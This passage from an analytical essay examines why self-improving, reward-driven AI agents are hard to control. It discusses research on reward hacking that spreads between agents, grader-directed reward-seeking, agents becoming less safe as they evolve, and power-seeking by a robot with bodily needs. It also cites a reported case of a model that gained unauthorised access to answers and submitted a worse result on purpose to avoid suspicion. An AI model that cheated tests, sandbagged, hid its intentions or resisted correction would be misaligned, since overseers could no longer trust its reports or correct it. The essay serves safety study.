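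Byrnes thinks the problem may be solvable. People have both selfish and kind impulses, and he estimates that their equivalent of an intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, though nobody knows what those lines are. He also makes a more alarming claim, that LeCun's proposal as written would almost certainly produce agents that want to kill us. This claim is much less secure because it depends on his guesses about a vague design and on how an extremely capable planner would behave.

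### Rewards that users can correct

If nobody can write the right rule in advance, people could correct a flawed one as they go. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes that a neural network calculate the reward from measurements of the world, and that users' feedback adjust which measurements count.

Suppose a user asks an agent to improve their fitness. The reward is at first the user's daily steps, in thousands, plus their hours of sleep. A plan with 20,000 steps and five hours of sleep earns 25, and a gentler one with 10,000 steps and eight hours earns 18. The exhausted user complains, and the network makes each hour of sleep count four times as much. The plans now earn 40 and 42, so the agent switches to the gentler one.

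Silver has suggested that the same process could stop an agent from covering the world in paperclips, because people's distress would change its reward early on. According to The Decoder, Silver and Sutton also think that slow real-world processes such as medical trials would hold back reckless progress.

Byrnes (2025) replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that adjusting the reward doesn't help if every available version is dangerous. An agent could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker and drug the user to sleep. With 100,000 steps and 12 hours of sleep, this would earn a reward of 112 before the complaint and 148 after it. If the designers make the user's satisfaction the overall goal, the agent can do best by forcing or manipulating the user into expressing satisfaction.

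Byrnes accepts that, at present, users can notice and punish these tricks while an agent is still weak. Developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. He expects this method to fail once an agent can plan around the correction, for instance by hiding what it intends to do. Feedback also comes too late if the agent's first serious offence is to copy itself to other computers. The gradual progress that LeCun finds reassuring wouldn't help much in that case, because each generation might look safe until one could conceal its faults.

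Byrnes also raises an objection to reinforcement learners in general that applies to LeCun's design. When an agent plans, it compares options using a learned estimate of value, which LeCun calls the critic, and this estimate can differ from the reward it was learned from. Many people refuse an addictive drug although taking it would feel good, and some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. We approve of these choices, but a designer might not want an agent to change its own rewards. A fixed intrinsic cost doesn't guarantee fixed goals, because the critic helps choose the plan.

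These criticisms are strongest for agents that learn almost everything from reward. Byrnes thinks the apparent kindness of today's language models is usually fairly trustworthy, because the models pick up human habits from human text. The agents proposed by LeCun and by Silver and Sutton would pick up far fewer of those habits.

### Needs that can be satisfied

Bodily needs might have an advantage over an ordinary score because they can be met. A robot that earns a point for every unit of energy it stores can always raise its score by getting another battery. The kitchen robot's hunger is zero at a charge of 30% or more, so a second battery wouldn't reduce its hunger today.

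The trouble is that the robot also cares about tomorrow. Say there is a 2% chance each day that nobody will recharge it, which would cause a discomfort of 10. The expected discomfort is 0.2 a day. If each later day counts for 1% less than the day before, the total is

0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20

In a numerical version of Byrnes's charging example, the robot gains 15 by taking control of the charger if the effort counts as 5, although its goal has never been more than a full battery. A robot that looked only one day ahead would gain just 0.2 and leave the charger alone. Byrnes similarly argues that short-term rewards reduce the motive to seize control but also prevent the agent from making useful long-term plans.

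An upper limit still makes the robot easier to restrain. The most it can gain by securing its energy supply is 20, so a penalty of 1,000 for resisting people would always outweigh that gain. An agent that earned a point for each unit of energy would accept the same penalty if it expected to collect 10,000 units. Needs with a limit therefore seem safer, provided that the designers can write a rule that recognises resistance, which is another version of the problem Byrnes describes. The designers would also have to limit the robot's other goals, since a robot with the goal of making ever more efficient solar cells could still seek resources without limit.

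Satisfaction can also stop an agent from learning. Metoyer's agents, which could reset their needs with a single action, almost never solved their puzzle. Open-ended learning needs a motive that doesn't run out, and curiosity is the obvious candidate in LeCun's list. Putting a low limit on curiosity would make an agent safer partly by making it less inclined to improve.

### A drive that adapts

*Artificial Id* proposes a drive that can change, whereas LeCun wants the basic drive to stay fixed. Today's agents depend on surrounding code, often called a harness, that tells them when to start, check their work, try again and stop. Shkolnikov would hand some of those decisions to an "artificial id", a component that decides whether the agent should continue, stop or do something else. A language model would then work out how to carry out the decision. The drive would carry over from one task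 to the next, and its designers would train it in many different environments.

So far, the only evidence comes from the simulated bacterium, which had no language model. Besides reversing its food sensors, Shkolnikov moved the food to a different source halfway through. In three runs, populations that kept evolving spent 80%, 54% and 72% of their time near the food, compared with 43%, 17% and 20% for populations that had stopped evolving. Being near food prolonged a controller's life throughout these runs, while the controllers' behavior changed, so the experiment is closer to LeCun's fixed cost with a trainable critic than to an agent that revises its own standards.

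Shkolnikov warns that an adaptive drive could come to favour breaking a safety rule if doing so helped the system keep going. The experiment didn't include a safety rule, but it produced controllers that stayed alive in a way nobody had intended. Shkolnikov proposes keeping permissions and firm limits outside the part that adapts. That should work for a spending limit, which a few lines of ordinary code can enforce. A limit on harming people would need code that recognises harm, which neither Shkolnikov's design nor LeCun's supplies.

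## Why unpredictable improvement makes agents harder to control

A firm limit on an agent works only if its designers know roughly what they need to prevent, and in open-ended search they may not. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) point out in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that designers can tell a computer to make an image classifier more accurate, but if they want an endless supply of inventions, they can only set up conditions in which inventions tend to appear. They compare these designers to regulators of an economy, who influence what companies make without designing any of it.

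Agents produced by such a search may also pursue something other than what the search rewarded. Evolution favours survival and reproduction, but people want food and sex, and they use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues think that much of what we value, such as love and justice, exists because people stopped putting reproduction above everything else. That was good for us, but a designer who wanted people to have as many descendants as possible would have lost control of them.

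Some of this unpredictability is intended. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system is open-ended only if its later products keep surprising the observer. If designers could foresee everything a search would find, they would have little reason to run it. But designers don't always need to predict what a system will do in order to control it. A chess player can't predict AlphaZero's next move, but knows that it will be legal and will probably help AlphaZero win. Designers might similarly be able to rule out harmful results without predicting the useful ones.

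Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether people can control a search that produces unpredictable improvements. Breeders have made foxes tame within 30 generations, so evolution can respond well to outside pressure. But releasing cane toads in Australia caused great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. To measure how predictable a search is, researchers could stop it partway, restart copies of it with different random numbers, and compare the results. They could also test whether a search can find many new behaviours without ever driving a robot into a wall. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that limits that worked early on may stop working as the system changes, so people have to keep updating them.

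Unpredictable improvement can cause three problems. An agent may gain abilities that nobody knows about, which would make the limits placed on it too weak. Its goals may change, so that it uses known abilities for different purposes. The tests that guide its improvement may also stop measuring what they should, which is especially troublesome because poor tests can hide new abilities and changed goals.

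### When the best score is partly luck

Tests can mislead even when nobody cheats. Suppose a system makes 100 variants of an agent and keeps the one with the highest test score. Each score is the variant's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance.

If we measure everything in standard deviations of quality, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41. The highest of 100 values from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected lead of the top scorer is

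2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so half of the winner's lead comes from error. Its true quality is only about 1.8 standard deviations above average.

The winner is still much better than average, so this alone doesn't make improvement harmful. A search that repeats the process will keep improving, though more slowly than its scores do. With 10,000 variants, the winner's expected lead rises to about 5.4, of which 2.7 is real. Random error exaggerates progress but doesn't push the search in any particular direction.

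The error is harmful when it raises the score of something bad. Suppose that one of the 100 variants is no better than average but exploits a flaw in the test that adds 5 to its score. It would come first about nine times in ten. A longer search would also be more likely to find such a flaw.

Error also matters more as the room for real improvement shrinks. If the variants are so close in quality that error varies three times as much as quality does, nine-tenths of the winner's lead is error. An agent that has solved most of its benchmark may be in this position. If the benchmark doesn't measure safety, the agent's later "improvements" could then include changes that make it less safe without making it better at its work.

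### Faster progress towards the wrong target

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study errors that have a direction. They model a population whose members each choose between two actions. In each generation, only one action pays off, and everyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. If the first action pays off 60% of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose it. If everyone made the same choice, the population would eventually die out.

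The long-run growth that a population loses by behaving differently is its *growth regret*:

regret = p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Here p is the probability that the first action pays off, and f is the share of the population that chooses it. If p is 0.6 and f is 0.4, the regret is 0.081, so the population typically grows about 8% less per generation than it could.

Lo and Zhao imagine that p suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. Only one member in 10,000 already behaves correctly for the new conditions. They simulated how many generations a population would need to remove 99% of its regret:

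| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Natural selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, plus learning that closes a tenth of the gap and passes to offspring | 22 |
| The same, plus one experimental variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with ten variants and an evaluator that picks the best | 3.9 |

The last two rows represent AI agents that direct their own improvement. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half. Adding variants always speeds up adaptation, but each extra one helps less.

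They then give the evaluator the wrong target. The agent's measured performance improves exactly as fast as before, and extra variants still speed it up, but the agent settles permanently on the wrong behaviour. Suppose the target is 0.7 when the best behaviour is 0.6. An agent that starts at 0.4 and makes average progress with one variant will pass 0.6 after about three generations. Its behaviour improves until then, but afterwards it gets worse while its score keeps rising, and its regret settles at about 0.023.

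Natural selection eventually corrects the population, because members that have kept the right behaviour have more offspring, but this is slow. With the target at 0.7, these members would need roughly 400 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population. With the target at 0.61, they would need about 44,000. A smaller error does less damage in each generation but lasts much longer.

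The model reduces behaviour to a single number and assumes that the evaluator is wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often real evaluators are wrong. It does show why searching harder doesn't fix a bad test. Lo and Zhao give a real example, in which the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a check.

Natural selection in this model depends on what really happens rather than on an evaluator's opinion, so someone who thinks agents need something like pain and pleasure might see it as an argument for giving them a stake. But selection depends only on reproduction. An agent's own survival would be an equally independent test, yet Shkolnikov's simulated bacteria passed such a test without behaving as their designer intended.

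### Drift in agents that change themselves

Real agents can also lose good behaviour as they improve. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this could happen. An agent's goals may drift as it trains on its own data, it may learn from experience that misbehaviour is rewarded, and it may write tools with security flaws. The survey found no benchmark that tracks an agent's safety as it changes over a long period. Much of this draws on *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which measured the safety of agents before and after they improved themselves.

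Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through a collection of programming tasks for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned, then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without its notes but only 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The language model hadn't changed, and the notes came from ordinary programming. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised refusals to only 66.9%.

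Another agent handled customer service for 100 simulated rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings.

In a third experiment, a program reorganised how an agent worked on coding problems. After 20 rounds of changes, the best arrangement was to make three attempts at each problem and combine them into one answer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which was sometimes the more harmful one.

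Selection alone could explain most of that fall. If each attempt independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step prefers any answer to a refusal, the chance that the agent refuses is

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

or 4.8%, close to what they observed. The attempts may not have been fully independent, but an agent can clearly become less safe without any change in what its language model is inclined to do.

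These experiments measured refusals and unsafe actions, so they don't show that any agent's goals had changed. The coding agent may have overlooked a rule among many notes about how to finish programs. The cause affects the remedy, because a reminder may help an agent that has overlooked a rule but is unlikely to help one that is pursuing a different goal.

The experiments on tools bear more directly on the problem of unknown abilities. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they might write a tool, then a similar task where careless use of that tool would be dangerous. For example, a tool for unpacking files is safe until someone supplies an archive that overwrites system files. Across eight language models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and tested whether six models would turn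 the projects into tools, even the model that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised this rate to 69%. An agent that collects tools for months could therefore acquire abilities that neither it nor its designers have detected.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A system that improves by building on earlier work has to let its agents see that work. For example, the 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on the equations of fluid flow shared their intermediate findings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when some of the shared work is dishonest.

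Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write special code to satisfy them, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The rate of cheating depended greatly on what an agent had seen:

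| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, nearly always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The last row is perhaps the most worrying. The reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and a third of the agents that could see that code also cheated.

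Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may serve as permission, and some agents cited the acceptance as a reason in their written reasoning. The cheat also demonstrates a method that works, which may be why even rejected cheats spread. Permission seems to matter by itself, since 30 of 68 agents cheated when told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this.

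One experiment used networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and nothing in the record marked any work as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% within three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings that the test was faulty. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, warnings worked less well if the record already marked the cheat as accepted. In that case 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label.

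None of this changed the language models, so the agents had not acquired a lasting tendency to cheat. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. The danger would be greater if a company later trained a model on the accepted work, because that training could make the tendency to cheat last.

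Models also differed in how they responded to cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models probably depends on the setting. All the problems had the same kind of faulty test, so it is unclear how far such cheating would spread in other work.

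### Learning to please the grader

An agent may cheat because it sees others do so, or because training has taught it to care about its score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, which is whatever process scores its output. Reward hacking can happen without any such beliefs.

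Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to help people and a model that wants a high score behave identically when helping people scores well. The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed:

1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
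2. They wrote a second collection with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of a model on each collection.
4. They gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

They used saved copies from an early and a late stage of training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without any safety training. The share of attempts in which the model broke its promise was:

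| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about what the grader wanted changed how often it broke its promise by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. Before it read any documents, the late model already broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader did not want honesty. The late difference therefore came mostly from the model becoming more honest when it expected honesty to score well.

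Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with questions of style with no moral importance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader when the grader disagreed with users or OpenAI's leadership. Its choices between the other authorities changed much less. The trend varied from task to task, and a released model that has had safety training might behave differently.

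The post *Physics of RL* suggests why training might have this effect. Its mathematical toy model predicts that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues made a similar prediction for training with a fixed amount of computing power in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*.

Suppose a model trains for 10,000 steps, split evenly across 100 kinds of task, and each kind has its own useful trick. Training can strengthen each trick in only about 100 steps. But a habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful in every task, so training could strengthen it in as many as 10,000. With only two kinds of task, each trick would get 5,000 steps, and the general habit would have a much smaller advantage.

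If this is right, it is a problem for open-ended learning, which needs variety, as AdA's learning did. A wider range of tasks could keep an agent improving for longer but also make it more likely to learn that the score is what matters.

### What affect would add

None of these agents had a body to look after. Giving them one would add a motive unrelated to their work. As Byrnes argued about LeCun's robot, an agent with bodily needs has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

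Man and Damasio recognised that a machine concerned with its own survival could endanger people, and they proposed giving it empathy. If a robot's feelings depended on the feelings of others, hurting someone would also be bad for the robot. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* tested a simple version of this idea with simulated agents that had to keep themselves in good condition. The agents helped a partner in need only when the partner's condition directly affected their own, not when they could merely see that the partner was in trouble.

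This is encouraging, but it depends on how strongly the robot's condition follows other people's. Suppose a robot wants to minimise

own need + w × the other person's distress

and its need for power is 8. It can remove that need by taking electricity from someone's heater, which would cause a distress of 10. If w is 0.5, taking the electricity leaves a total of 5, so the robot takes it. If w is 1, the total would be 10, so the robot leaves the heater alone. A designer would have to choose w well for situations that nobody has imagined.

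The robot also has to know how distressed the person is. In a simulation, the program can copy one agent's condition into another. A real robot would have to infer distress from the person's face or voice, and could lower its estimate by sedating them. This kind of empathy is therefore open to Byrnes's objection to LeCun's design, that nobody knows how to write a rule for human welfare.

The AI researcher Ali Minai argued in 2025 that general intelligence brings both autonomy and risk. If so, leaving out pain and hunger isn't enough to make a generally intelligent agent safe. An agent that handles unforeseen situations has to make decisions that nobody has reviewed, whether or not it feels anything.

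Heylighen is more optimistic about machines without drives. He argues that language models won't seek power because they lack the inborn values that living things need to stay alive. But o3 had no bodily needs, and its training still produced a fairly general tendency to pursue what the grader would reward, even against its developers' wishes. So an agent can acquire something that works like a drive, such as reward-seeking, without having a body to protect.

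Heylighen could fairly reply that wanting a good score is not the same as wanting power. A model that breaks a promise to finish a programming task gains no lasting control over anything. But a strong enough interest in scores could give a model a reason to interfere with whoever awards them. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This falls well short of seeking power in general, but the model got around a restriction and hid the result, and neither hunger nor fear is needed to explain why.

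Heylighen's conclusion may be right for many current models, but his reason for it is too weak, because training can give a model aims even though it didn't evolve. An agent without bodily needs lacks one motive for resisting control but can still have others.

Affect might have one advantage for control, because designers who build in a need for electrical power know it is there and can set an upper limit on it. By contrast, o3 learned to seek reward without anyone at OpenAI programming it to, and measuring this took a special experiment. But a built-in need wouldn't replace learned reward-seeking. A robot trained the same way as o3 might try both to satisfy its grader and to keep its battery charged.

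There is also little reason to expect pain or pleasure to prevent the failures described above. The customer-service agent went wrong because a bad refund earned a high rating. If high ratings had felt good, it would presumably have learned the same lesson, perhaps faster. Pain would have helped only if giving the refund had hurt, and to arrange that, someone would have had to recognise in advance that the refund was a mistake.

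Tame foxes and dogs show that creatures with strong feelings can still be safe to live with. But breeders controlled the animals' food, movements and reproduction. They could also safely misjudge an individual fox, since it couldn't copy itself or rewrite its own brain. An agent that can do these things would be much harder to tame this way.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest protection against lucky scores is a fresh test. In the example with 100 variants, the winner leads by about 3.5 on the first test, but its real advantage is only about 1.8, which is also its expected lead on a second test with new, independent errors. A second test doesn't help if it has the same flaw as the first, because a variant that gains 5 points by exploiting that flaw will gain them again. The second test also becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to choose a winner, because variants that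 score well on it by luck are then more likely to survive.

Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and that warnings reach the team before it accepts the work. The large effect of warnings supports this. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but the experiments didn't include this. It would also hide some failures from later agents, and the Mendel Gödel Machine improved by studying failures.

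Gao and colleagues recommend running new tools in isolation, recording every change an agent makes to itself and keeping earlier versions known to be safe. Restoring one of those versions can undo a harmful change to the agent's code or memory, but not what the agent has already done, such as sending out private data. Someone also has to notice the problem first, and the customer-service agent showed no sign of trouble in its early checks.

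Lo and Zhao would also require a person's approval for important actions and for changes to an agent's basic goals. This is practical when such changes are rare. If a system proposed 1,000 changes a day and each took 15 minutes to review, the work would take 250 hours, or more than 30 people working full time. The reviewers would probably rely on another AI system, which would also need testing. Lo and Zhao therefore suggest that people may sometimes have to limit or pause the search when changes arrive faster than anyone can assess them. That would protect people from improvements they don't understand, but it would also delay ones they want.

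Reward-seeking makes testing less reliable, because a reward-seeking model will behave well whenever it detects that it is being graded. In examples from Højmark and colleagues, models recognised a question about graders and users as a test and chose the users because the models predicted that this answer would score better. Training a model to treat invented documents as true partly avoids this problem, since the question then doesn't reveal the grader's preference. But the method requires access to the model's weights and separate training for each belief. Its results also apply only to the kinds of task tested, and an open-ended agent keeps moving on to new ones.
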